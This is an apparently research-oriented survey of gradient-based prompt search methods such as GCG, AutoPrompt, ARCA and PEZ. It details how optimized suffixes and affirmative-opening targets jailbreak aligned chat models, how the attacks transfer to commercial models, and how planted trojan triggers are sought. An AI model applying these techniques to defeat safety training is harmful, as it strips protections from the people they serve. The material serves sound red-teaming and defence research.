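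The conjecture had some theoretical support. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Wolf and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour with a nonzero probability. But such a prompt might have to be far longer than 30 tokens, and a search might not find it even if it exists.

### Position

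ARCA's drop from 61% to 2% on LLaMA shows that the amount of fixed text after the trigger matters. The cause is probably attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens available to that position, so any weight on the fixed text leaves less for the trigger.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, prove a limit of this kind for a single attention layer. Suppose a trigger of $k$ tokens stands in front of fixed text, and an attacker wants the layer to produce a certain output vector at some position in that text. No trigger of this length can do it if

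$$\|Y_{\perp}\| > k\,\gamma .$$

$Y_{\perp}$ is the part of the layer's output from the fixed text alone that is at right angles to the wanted vector. The trigger has to cancel this part. The value of $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the token vectors. Its denominator includes a sum over all the fixed tokens, so $\gamma$ and the limit on what the trigger can cancel both tend to shrink as the fixed text gets longer. The limit grows with the trigger's length. The theorem only shows that some outputs are impossible, and it covers one layer rather than a whole model.

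In practice, a better search can often steer a model's output even when fixed text follows the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues put up to ten tokens in front of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and tried to make plain Llama and Falcon models write a chosen next token. They used a simple greedy search for prefixes of up to three tokens and GCG for longer ones. They succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next in Wikipedia, which is often an easy target. When they drew targets evenly from Falcon-7b's whole ranking of next tokens by probability, they succeeded 46% of the time.

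The same seems to be true of chat models. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests, with the trigger placed either before or after the request. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 91% of the time with the trigger after the request and 83% with it before. On Llama-2-Chat the rates were 40% and 35%. On Qwen2.5 the trigger worked better before the request, with a success rate of 60% compared with 45% after it. These differences are much smaller than the 59-point difference for ARCA on LLaMA, although the targets and the test of success differed.

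GCG also had the chat marker after its trigger in every case. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) helps explain why the marker doesn't stop it. The attacker can't change the marker's tokens, but the vectors the model computes for them depend on everything before them, including the trigger. When the researchers blocked attention from the trigger to the fixed tokens just before the reply in 1,000 successful GCG attacks on Google's Gemma 2, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the trigger to other parts of the text made them fail only occasionally.

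They also ran the reverse experiment, replacing the attention outputs at the fixed tokens in failed attacks with those from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So the trigger affects the reply mainly through the fixed tokens between them.

### Target

A toxic phrase is an improbable way to open a polite reply, and the search has to make up the whole difference. Suppose a plain model gives the phrase a probability of one in 10,000 and an aligned model one in 100 million. The loss starts at 9.2 on the first and 18.4 on the second, and has to fall below 0.69 on both to guarantee the phrase. Longer phrases are harder too, as Jones and colleagues found with ARCA. (GCG avoided toxic phrases as targets and aimed for an affirmative opening instead.)

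Still, targets like those in the Vicuna experiment can be reached. Geiping and colleagues used GCG on Llama-2-Chat, which had been trained extensively for safety, and kept the chat format. With triggers of 8 or 16 tokens, they found several prompts that made the model reply with a short profanity every time. A 256-token trigger made it recite a fixed list of random numbers, also every time. The numbers are harmless, but the model was also unlikely to start with them, because it had learned to begin its replies by agreeing or refusing.

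These are selected examples, not success rates over a set of targets. Several of the profane prompts contained the target phrase or a near copy of it, so the model may partly have been repeating its input. ARCA's original tests ruled this out by banning tokens shared between the prompt and the output.

### Training

The effect of alignment training is harder to isolate, because no experiment here compares two models that differ only in whether they were trained to refuse. The image attacks and the Llama-2-Chat examples show that attacks can overcome alignment training, but it may still make the search much harder. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, GCG with the trigger after the request succeeded on 94% of requests to a Mistral chat model, 40% to Llama-2-Chat and 11% to a DeepSeek chat model. Differences in alignment training may explain part of this range, but the models also differ in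 their data and tokenizers.

A low score such as DeepSeek's 11% has the same two possible explanations as ARCA's 8% on Vicuna. One is that GCG is failing to find prompts that exist.

### Search

The GPT-2 tests are the most direct evidence that the search itself was at fault, since they involved no alignment training and every test had a solution. GCG's later success is consistent with this, because Ben-Tov and Sharif describe GCG as a set of subtle modifications to AutoPrompt, so getting past the chat format and refusal training did not require an entirely new kind of method. But GCG changed the target as well as the search, and its success alone can't show how much each change contributed.

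*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) later tested the effect of changing only how the search proceeded. It used BEAST, a gradient-free search, on a Llama 3 model trained to ignore instructions planted in its input. BEAST failed on all 20 test cases when it attacked the finished model directly, but succeeded on 80% of them when it worked up to that model in stages, starting each stage from the triggers it had already found.

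## What did greedy coordinate gradient change?

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which adds a 20-token suffix to a user's request and searches for tokens that make an aligned chat model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They credit its success to targeting a reply that begins with agreement, comparing replacements at every position in the suffix, and optimizing a single suffix for many requests and several models. They write that all three elements already existed in very similar forms, and that combining them carefully made the attack reliable. Their main comparison varies only the search, so the evidence for the other two elements is less direct.

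### A reply that begins by agreeing

Suppose a chat model has learned to refuse to write about the weather, and a user asks it for a poem about rain. GCG would aim for a reply that begins *Sure, here is a poem about rain*. The loss covers only those opening words. The hope is that once the model has begun to agree, it will go on to write the poem.

People were already using this trick by hand. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call it prefix injection, where the user tells the model to start its reply with an eager phrase. They suggest that this sets two parts of the model's training against its safety training. First, developers train models to follow harmless instructions, and an instruction about opening words looks harmless. Second, once the phrase is there, a refusal becomes unlikely because refusals rarely follow agreement in the pretraining data. The wording of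 the phrase matters, since GPT-4 stopped giving the answers it was supposed to withhold when Wei and colleagues had it begin with "Hello!" instead.

The other precedent is the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which also set toxic targets for only the start of the reply. They found that a model that begins its reply with harmful text continues to produce it, so the attacker doesn't need to control the rest.

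GCG searches for tokens that raise the probability of the opening, so it can work on a model that doesn't follow a plain instruction to use that opening. Most commercial models of the time didn't follow such an instruction. When Zou and colleagues told the models to start with "Sure, here's", GPT-4 complied with 13.1% of harmful requests, GPT-3.5 with 5.7%, and Claude and PaLM-2 with none. Still, the search sometimes produced a similar instruction. Part of one optimized suffix was a request, in broken English, to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" in it.

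Zou and colleagues give two reasons against using a complete harmful answer as the target. A request has many possible answers, and the model may be unlikely to produce the one the attacker wrote. A complete answer would also fit only one request, while they wanted a suffix that works for many.

Aiming for the word *Sure* alone has the opposite problem. One token was often enough in the earlier image attacks, but a text suffix can change the user's request. It might replace the request with one for a joke, and the model would then output "Sure" followed by a joke. Repeating the original request in the target rules this out.

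An affirmative opening is also easier to reach than most phrases of the same length. Suppose the model gives *Sure* a probability of 0.001 as the first token, and each of the next seven tokens a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones. The loss is then 6.9 for the first token and only 0.7 for the other seven combined. If the target were an odd phrase of eight tokens with a probability of 0.05 each, the loss would be 24, and the search would have to raise the probability of every token.

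The standard opening is probably not the best target, though. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked Google's Gemma 3 with a variant of GCG and replaced the usual target with the first 20 tokens of a reply from a copy of the model that no longer refused. The resulting suffixes had a median success score on other requests more than 1.5 times as high as those made with the usual target. A model may not naturally begin with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here is" when it complies.

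### One step of the search

Each step changes one token of the suffix:

1. Run the model forward and backward once, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens that the first-order approximation ranks highest. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible replacements.
3. Draw 512 of these at random, each time picking a position and then a token from its list.
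4. Compute the true loss for all 512 new suffixes, and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps. Nearly all the computation is in the fourth part, which takes 512 forward passes.

The search tests only a tenth of the replacements at each step, so it usually misses the best one. Any particular replacement has about a 9.5% chance of being in the batch, slightly below 10% because random draws sometimes repeat. But the search doesn't need the best replacement at every step, and the batch has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of the 50 best.

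The draw is also uniform within each list, so the 256th token is as likely to enter the batch as the first. This may do little harm, because in the *ADAPT* experiments the estimate poorly predicted which of the top-ranked tokens was best.

The published algorithm accepts whichever of the 512 tested replacements has the lowest loss, even if all of them raise the loss above that of the current suffix. This lets the search leave a suffix that no tested replacement improves, but it also means the loss sometimes rises, so someone running it should record the best suffix found so far.

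The search chooses tokens, but a user types text. If the search puts the tokens *sun* and *flower* next to each other, the text reads *sunflower*, which the tokenizer may turn into a single token. The model would then receive a different input from the one the search tested. The version of GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's software library therefore filters out candidates whose tokens change when it converts them to text and back.

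### Choosing the position last

AutoPrompt chooses a position first, so all its candidates in each step replace the same token. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor difference with a surprisingly large effect.

Suppose the suffix has three positions, and the best available replacements would lower the loss by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, respectively. If AutoPrompt is working on the first position, it can lower the loss by at most 0.1 in that step. A search over all three positions can lower it by 0.9, provided that the batch includes that replacement. If AutoPrompt chose a position at random and always found the best token there, it would lower the loss by 0.4 on average.

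This example may overstate the advantage over a whole run. If AutoPrompt takes the positions in turn and the gains add up, both methods will have gained 1.2 after three steps. The order matters when the gains depend on each other. Changing the second token gives the model a different suffix, so the best replacement at the first position may now gain 0.6 or nothing. GCG can return to whichever position has the largest gain, while AutoPrompt is limited to the next position in turn. With 20 positions, AutoPrompt may spend many steps on tokens that hardly matter.

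Comparing all positions takes no extra gradient computation, because the backward pass already computes a gradient for every token of the suffix. AutoPrompt has gradients for all 20 positions but uses only the gradient at one position at each step.

HotFlip, the oldest of these methods, already compared positions, choosing both the position and the replacement from a single ranking. *OutFlip* (2021), which adapts HotFlip to generate sentences outside a classifier's known categories, writes this choice as one maximization over positions and words. But HotFlip's search relied on estimates. AutoPrompt tested the candidates but no longer compared positions. GCG does both, and it compares positions by their true losses instead of by estimates.

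### Did equal batches mean equal searches?

Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt with the same settings as GCG, using a batch size of 512 and the 256 highest-ranked tokens. They stress that both methods therefore used the same number of forward passes per step, and they attribute the difference in results to the choice of position.

Trying 256 tokens at one position produces only 256 different suffixes. If AutoPrompt really ran 512 tests per step, at least half of them were repeats. Shin and colleagues' original method didn't have this problem because it ran one test for each of its 10 to 100 candidates. The GCG paper's description of its baselines gives the settings of 256 and 512 but doesn't explain how AutoPrompt filled its batch.

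The table covers two possibilities. In the first, AutoPrompt draws its 512 candidates at random from the list, as GCG does. In the second, it tests each of the 256 candidates once. The last row assumes that AutoPrompt also picks its position at random.

| | GCG | AutoPrompt, random draws | AutoPrompt, each candidate once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes for testing | 512 | 512 | 256 |
| Different suffixes tested, on average | 487 | 221 | 256 |
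| Chance of testing the best of the 5,120 replacements | 9.5% | 4.3% | 5.0% |

So GCG tried about twice as many different suffixes per step, and some of its lead may come from this rather than from comparing positions. If good replacements were spread evenly over the suffix, 256 different candidates from one position would work as well as 256 from twenty. Comparing positions has a benefit of its own only if some positions are more promising than others at a given moment. That seems likely, but the experiment doesn't show it separately.

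Giving AutoPrompt a list of 512 tokens would be a fairer test, though the added tokens would all rank lower and so might be worse. There is some reason to doubt that the longer list would close the gap. On Vicuna, GCG's loss fell quickly to a low level and then improved only gradually, so most of its lead appeared early in the run. If AutoPrompt had only needed twice as many tests, it would have made up much of that lead by the end.

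The question also affects later work. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on chat models, adapted AutoPrompt following the GCG paper and describes it as similar to GCG except in how it selects candidates. Ben-Tov and Sharif also cited the GCG paper when they gave AutoPrompt 512 candidates from the top 256 at each position.

### One suffix for many requests

The third element goes back to universal triggers, which Wallace and colleagues had optimized on batches of inputs and sometimes on two models at once. GCG sums the gradients for several requests to make its lists, then sums the losses to choose among the candidates. Each request has its own affirmative target, so a suffix for both the poem about rain and a question about tides would have to make the model begin one reply with *Sure, here is a poem about rain* and the other with *Sure, here is an explanation of tides*.

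Before adding the gradients, GCG clips each one to a length of 1. Otherwise a single request with a very large gradient could determine the whole ranking.

The main novelty is that the search adds requests one at a time. It starts with one and adds the next only when it has a suffix that works for all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than starting with every request, but they don't report by how much. A plausible reason is that a random suffix works for none of the requests, and their gradients then point in different directions. A suffix that already works for one request probably has features that help with others.

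Adding requests gradually also saves computation. Testing 512 candidates on 25 requests takes 12,800 forward passes per step, but the early steps need only 512.

The search can include several models in the same way. If two models share a tokenizer, the entries of their one-hot gradients correspond to the same tokens, so the search can add the gradients together even if the models have completely different embeddings. A method that adjusts the embeddings themselves can't do this so easily, because the same vector has different meanings in different models.

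### The comparison with older methods

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark they wrote. For each of its 500 harmful strings, which average 16 tokens, the attacker has to make the model output the string exactly. For each of its 500 harmful requests, any reasonable attempt by the model to comply counts as a success, though judging this sometimes takes a human. They compared GCG with GBDA, PEZ and AutoPrompt on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, using the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests. All methods optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps.

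The table gives success rates in percent. For the last two columns, each method optimized one suffix on 25 requests, and the researchers then tested each suffix on those 25 and on 100 others.

| Model | Method | Exact string | One suffix per request | One suffix for all: the 25 requests | One suffix for all: 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
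| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

The difference between the searches is clearest on the exact strings, where every method has the same target and no affirmative opening is involved. The final losses on Vicuna, 0.5 for AutoPrompt and 0.1 for GCG, explain why the gap is so wide. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a typical token of the string had a probability of about 0.61 with AutoPrompt and 0.90 with GCG. The model has to get every token right, so a 16-token string would have a probability of about 0.0003 with AutoPrompt and 0.2 with GCG. A moderately better search can therefore succeed far more often when the target is long and exact.

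On Vicuna, this advantage disappeared when the attacker only wanted the model to comply. AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of individual requests, and its single suffix matched GCG's on held-out requests. It had produced only 25% of the exact strings on the same model. An algorithm from 2020 was therefore enough to get past Vicuna's refusal training once the target changed. The test of success also became looser, since any attempt at compliance counted, so the jump from 25% to 95% can't all be due to the affirmative opening.

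The target wasn't enough by itself, since GBDA and PEZ used the same openings as targets and almost never succeeded, even on Vicuna. But they also used less computation. Zou and colleagues ran each of these methods on 16 sequences at a time and kept the best at the end. If each sequence took one forward and one backward pass per step, a run took 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes, while a GCG run on one request takes 256,000 forward passes just to test candidates. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so GCG used about ten times as much in total. The comparison with AutoPrompt is fairer, despite the problem with repeated candidates.

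The search method mattered on Llama-2-Chat, where GCG succeeded on 84% of held-out requests and AutoPrompt on 35% when each used one suffix for many requests. *HarmBench* reports that Llama-2-Chat's developers had people attack the model by hand over several rounds and trained it against those attacks, while Vicuna learned from conversations with other chat models. An easy target and a mediocre search may be enough for a model that refuses weakly, while more thorough training leaves fewer suffixes that work.

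On Llama-2-Chat, GCG did better with one suffix for 25 requests (88%) than with a separate suffix for each request (56%), which is puzzling because a separate suffix can adapt to its request. One possible reason is that a suffix for a single request may get the model to produce the opening words of a compliant answer but not the rest, so the model then refuses. A suffix that has to work for 25 requests can't rely on the details of any of them. The longer search for a shared suffix also used more computation, since it tested each candidate on up to 25 requests. But AutoPrompt had the same advantages, and its success rate fell from 45% with separate suffixes to 36% with a shared one.

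Each universal result comes from a single suffix, so luck may also have affected the difference between 84% and 35%. Another run of each method might have given a larger or smaller difference. Heidenreich and Williams had found with GPT-2 that repeated searches for the same kind of trigger could give very different results. For the individual requests, where each method ran 100 separate searches, GCG's lead on Llama-2-Chat was only 11 points.

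The held-out requests were also less new than the name suggests. *HarmBench* found only 58 distinct requests in AdvBench after removing those that asked for the same thing in different words. If the repeats were spread evenly, about a third of the held-out requests would match one of the 25 used in the search. This makes the suffixes look more universal than they were, but it affects all four methods, so it doesn't explain the gaps between them.

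### The missing baseline

ARCA was not in the comparison, although it was the most recent of the older gradient searches and had beaten AutoPrompt and GBDA in tests by Jones and colleagues. Zou and colleagues discuss it only as a possible improvement. They believe a version that compares all positions could outperform GCG, but they chose the more basic approach for simplicity.

GCG leaves out ARCA's averaging over random tokens, which had helped on GPT-2 and GPT-J and might have helped on Llama-2-Chat too. The table therefore shows only that GCG was better than the three earlier searches that Zou and colleagues ran.

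ARCA might also have done badly. *HarmBench* left it out of its comparison because the code that Jones and colleagues released did not give good results for targets longer than a few tokens. Affirmative openings that repeat the request are longer than that, as are most AdvBench strings.

AutoPrompt's results on Vicuna make it surprising that nobody had used it this way before. Zou and colleagues suspect that researchers were still thinking about classifiers. A nonsensical input that fools a classifier proves little because it may have no correct label, so researchers focused on preserving the input's original meaning. Attacks on chat models don't have this problem, because the model is not supposed to give the harmful answer however strange the suffix is. Models whose answers could do real harm had also only just appeared.

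### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

Zou and colleagues then tried their suffixes on models whose weights they didn't have. They optimized two suffixes on Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a third on those two models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. The test used 388 new harmful requests. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Claude and PaLM-2 refused them all.

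The headline figures count a request as a success if any of the three optimized suffixes worked, or if all three joined together did. By this measure, the attack succeeded on about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66% to PaLM-2, 48% to Claude 1 and 2.1% to Claude 2. For GPT-4, the paper gives 47% in one place and 54% in another. The best of the three optimized suffixes, used alone, reached only 47% on GPT-3.5 and 35% on GPT-4.

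Suffixes from Vicuna may have worked unusually well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes Vicuna partly a copy of ChatGPT. Refusal training may not be the only reason for Claude 2's low figure. Its chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model, and a word game that disguised key terms got at least one request through.

In the run with four models, transfer to the commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the open models kept falling. The later steps apparently fitted the suffix to quirks of Vicuna and Guanaco. Before publishing, Zou and colleagues informed the companies whose models they had attacked, and they expected the paper's examples to stop working soon.

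## How do the methods rank when others run them on the same task?

Jones and colleagues ranked ARCA first and Zou and colleagues ranked GCG first, but neither group compared the two methods. Other researchers have since compared the older searches directly, and their rankings vary by task.

### Fourteen methods on one budget

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the broadest comparison, testing 14 search methods in their software library, TROPT, including HotFlip, AutoPrompt, GBDA, PEZ, ARCA and GCG. Each method had to find a 20-token suffix that makes a chat model begin its reply to a harmful request by agreeing, which is the task GCG was made for. The targets were four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Each method attacked 15 requests on each model, from three random starting points per request.

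Every run had the same limit of 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, about what GCG uses with its original settings. This avoids one objection to the GCG paper's comparison, which gave PEZ and GBDA much less computation than GCG.

Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods in each run by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks, so 1 is the best possible score and 14 the worst. HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other method. The continuous relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, still did badly with equal computation. They and two beam searches ranked below the remaining nine methods, which include AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG.

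GCG's average rank was about 5. Two of its later variants ranked better, PAL at about 3 and MAC at about 3.5, though only PAL's lead over GCG was clearly significant. Methods that reached a lower loss also tended to get more harmful answers from the models.

The older methods were not exactly the ones in the original papers:

| Method | Original version | Version in TROPT |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Beam search, usually with a beam of ten | Makes the single best-ranked flip at each step |
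| AutoPrompt | Tests 10 to 100 candidates per update | Tests 512 candidates drawn from the top 256 |
| ARCA | Averages 32 gradients, tests 32 candidates | Averages 32 gradients, tests 512 candidates drawn from the top 256 |
| GBDA | Starts near a given text and penalizes changes in meaning | Starts at random and optimizes only the target reply |
| PEZ | Step sizes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on text tasks | Step size of 0.1 |

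The version of HotFlip that came last was therefore a weakened one, without the beam search that gave the original some protection against bad estimates. AutoPrompt and ARCA were run with GCG's settings, which makes the comparison fairer in one way, but those settings may not suit them. Ben-Tov and Sharif left tuning each method for each model to future work. They checked their GCG against a popular separate implementation, and the two reached almost the same average loss on Gemma 3 (0.60 and 0.63).

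They then repeated the comparison on an embedding model, which a search engine uses to match passages to queries. Each method had to add 30 tokens to a passage so that the model would place it close to queries on a chosen topic. The ranking hardly changed from the one on chat models (correlation 0.94). PAL, MAC and GCG led with average ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14. GASLITE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif had designed for this task, ranked below all three.

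### Does ARCA's averaging help?

In TROPT, ARCA did not rank above GCG on the embedding models, despite its averaging. Averaging also makes each update take more computation. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, an AutoPrompt update with 512 tests takes the equivalent of 515 forward passes and an ARCA update takes 608. ARCA therefore gets about 15% fewer updates than AutoPrompt from the same budget.

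Skapars and colleagues got a similar result when the task was to recover a model's exact prompt. ARCA did slightly worse than GCG, whether the methods had the model's next-token probabilities or only its output text. They gave both methods 700 steps with 700 candidates each, and averaged ARCA's gradients over ten random tokens.

But GCG also compares all positions, while ARCA works on one at a time. Averaging may still help a search limited to one position at a time, as it seemed to when Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with AutoPrompt. These results show only that averaging doesn't make up for that limit. GASLITE also averages gradients and ranked below GCG, but it differs from GCG in other ways too.

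### How much does the gradient contribute?

All the methods in this line assume that the gradient at the current prompt gives useful information about prompts with other tokens. One way to test this is to run the search without the gradient and measure how much worse it gets.

TROPT includes a search without gradients called RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers. Its candidates are therefore random replacements, and it keeps the one with the lowest true loss. Its average rank on the chat models was about 5, the same as GCG's. Two other searches without gradients also beat GBDA and PEZ, which use gradients at every step.

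RAL's result doesn't mean that the gradient is useless, because RAL also tests fewer candidates per step than GCG, 32 rather than 512. It can therefore take about 8,000 steps in the time GCG takes 500, and many small improvements may be a better use of that time than a few carefully chosen ones. PAL, which does use the gradient, ranked about two places above RAL, but it tests 128 candidates per step, so the gap could come from the gradient or from the number of candidates. On the embedding models, RAL fell behind GCG, which suggests that the gradient helped more there.

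*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) compared GCG with a random search on the task of finding a prompt that matched a picture according to CLIP. Each search ran for 3,000 steps with 512 candidates per step. Both found a good prompt within about 25 steps and then improved very slowly. GCG got somewhat higher CLIP scores, but the prompts from the two searches reproduced the picture about equally well.

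Williams and colleagues found this puzzling because PEZ, which gets all its information from the gradient, did well on the same task. One possible explanation is that the task was easy for any search that tests as many candidates as the random search, which tried 12,800 replacements in 25 steps. Random strings had also nearly matched optimized triggers on SNLI, though not on film reviews.

GCG may also not need a very accurate gradient, since it uses the true loss to make its final choice. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tests this by replacing GCG's gradient with the output of a trained predictor and leaving the rest of the search unchanged. The test is only informative on a model that GCG can attack, though. On one benchmark with Qwen3-4B, the exact gradient, the predicted gradient and random suffixes all succeeded 0% of the time, so that result doesn't show which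 is better.

### When the best score doesn't give the best picture

PEZ ranked near the bottom in TROPT, but it beat GCG at reproducing images in a study by Williams and colleagues. They generated ten images from each of 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, then searched for a prompt to match each image. They compared new images generated from the recovered prompts with the originals. One of the researchers, Zico Kolter, had also worked on GCG, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias toward PEZ.

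KID measures the difference between the two sets of images and is near 0 when they are alike. PEZ scored 0.048, about the same as BLIP-2 (0.049), a captioning model that does no search. GCG and the random search did worse. PEZ also used far less computation; by the estimate above, GCG used about 170 times as much.

The methods ranked differently on the CLIP score, which the searches were maximizing. GCG was among the top two, and PEZ was a close third. All the searches found prompts that scored higher than the originals. A prompt that beats the original on CLIP can't be better at recovering the original, so the extra score must come from something that doesn't carry over to the image generator. A stronger search may just increase this part of the score more.

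Williams and colleagues also noticed that PEZ's prompts stayed closer to the picture's subject. For a picture of a smiling goblin covered in branches, PEZ's prompt included *smiling*, *goofy*, *orc* and *tree*. GCG's included *trees* and *greener*, but also *criticalrole*, the name of a web series about a fantasy game. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that PEZ's update rule, which keeps pulling the stored vectors back toward zero, may stop it from relying on a few powerful tokens.

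The quality of PEZ's prompts fluctuated much more during the search than that of GCG's. PEZ's prompts were considerably worse on average, but its best were about as good, so the method depends on saving the best prompt found. This is easy when CLIP can score every prompt.

### Forcing an output is easier than finding the original prompt

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which PEZ and GBDA scored so low, measured how well a search could force an output and how well it could recover the original prompt.

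The organizers had trained a language model to produce 100 target texts in response to secret triggers, ten for each target. Contestants received all the targets but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. They could use at most two days on one A100 GPU. Maloyan and colleagues report results for the smaller of the competition's two models, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Both scores run from 0 to 1. One measures how much the model's output overlaps with the target, and the other measures how much the submitted triggers overlap with the secret ones.

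| Method | Producing the target | Recovering the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

ARCA was far better than GCG at producing the targets when both were run with the code from their original papers. But the winning team used GCG and got an almost perfect score. The difference between two versions of GCG was larger than the difference between any two methods, so the table is poor evidence for ranking ARCA above GCG. Most contestants eventually scored close to 1, some with simple evolutionary searches that use no gradients.

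Nobody did well at recovering the planted triggers. The winning score of 0.167 was no better than the 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences similar to the known triggers would score through accidental overlap. The searches easily found other prompts that produced the target at least as reliably as the planted ones. Improving the search cannot fix this, because the loss does not favor the planted triggers over those other prompts.

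In their main test, Skapars and colleagues gave the search the model's probability for every possible next token. A wrong prompt is very unlikely to match all of these more than 50,000 numbers exactly. In their second test, they gave the search only 25 tokens of output text. The table gives percentages for 10,000 random prompts and adds PEZ and GCG to the earlier results for ARCA and SODA.

| Method | Exact prompt, from probabilities | Tokens in the right place, from probabilities | Exact prompt, from text |
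|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5 | 83.8 | 3.6 |
| PEZ | 14.1 | 17.7 | 0.9 |
| GCG | 11.8 | 29.1 | 1.7 |
| ARCA | 10.1 | 15.9 | 1.6 |

Given the probabilities, PEZ recovered slightly more whole prompts than GCG, but GCG got many more individual tokens right. Given only the text, PEZ ranked below both GCG and ARCA. All the methods had the same objective within each test, so changing the available information was enough to change their ranking.

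SODA is a continuous relaxation like GBDA, but it regularly resets part of the search to escape bad solutions. Even plain gradient descent on the embeddings recovered 24.6% of the prompts from the probabilities, more than PEZ, GCG or ARCA. This is surprising given the failures of soft prompts described earlier. It probably worked because the loss in this task reaches zero only at the original prompt or very close to it, so a search that reaches zero ends up next to the right tokens. When many vectors give a low loss, as with a chat model's affirmative reply, the search can stop at one that is far from any good text.

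The same researchers measured how often a prompt that matched the output perfectly was still wrong. On prompts of up to three tokens, 98.2% of the solutions SODA reported were wrong when it had one token of output text to match. The figure fell to 15.0% with 25 tokens of text and to zero with the full probabilities. SODA also exactly recovered six planted triggers from a model made for the Trojan Detection Challenge, but unlike the contestants, it had the probabilities that the model produced after each trigger.

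### Tuning, time and prompt length

Skapars and colleagues wrote their own versions of the older methods and tuned them on 1,000 separate prompts. The best step size for PEZ was 1.7 when it had the probabilities and 2.5 when it had only text. TROPT used 0.1 throughout. The two studies used different models and losses, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a method whose best setting varies this much is likely to look worse when nobody tunes it. The versions also differed in other details, such as Skapars and colleagues' GCG changing the prompt only when the loss fell, unlike the published algorithm.

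*Claudini* (2026) tried to remove this problem by automatically tuning 25 methods before comparing them. It also used random tokens as targets, so that tricks designed for chat models would give no advantage. One of the methods, for example, originally gave the first target token five times the normal weight to help force an opening such as "Sure".

The ranking also depends on when the search stops. In TROPT, the order after a third of the full budget had a correlation of 0.98 with the final order, but after a thirtieth the correlation was only 0.58. Beam searches looked better early on because they reach a fairly low loss quickly and then stop improving. PAL was first and HotFlip last at every budget that Ben-Tov and Sharif checked. Comparisons that count steps instead of computation can favour either kind of method. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports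 4.0 GPU hours for GCG and 2.2 for GBDA in its search for a hidden prompt.

Longer prompts are harder to recover exactly. When SODA worked from the probabilities, its success rate fell from 95.9% with six tokens to 13.6% with ten. These searches were given the correct length in advance, as were GCG and GBDA in the search for a hidden prompt, but someone auditing a real model usually wouldn't know the length. Length mattered much less for pictures. Williams and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding tokens beyond eight for PEZ, GCG or random search. A picture has no single correct prompt, so a longer prompt doesn't give the search more tokens to get right.

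The evidence is mixed on whether longer prompts favour PEZ and GBDA, which can change every token at once, over GCG, which needs at least 30 steps to replace 30 tokens. Skapars and colleagues also tried to recover synthetic user messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal details. No method recovered a whole message. PEZ found 54 tokens of personal information and GCG found 29, but GCG found more ordinary tokens, 640 against 509.
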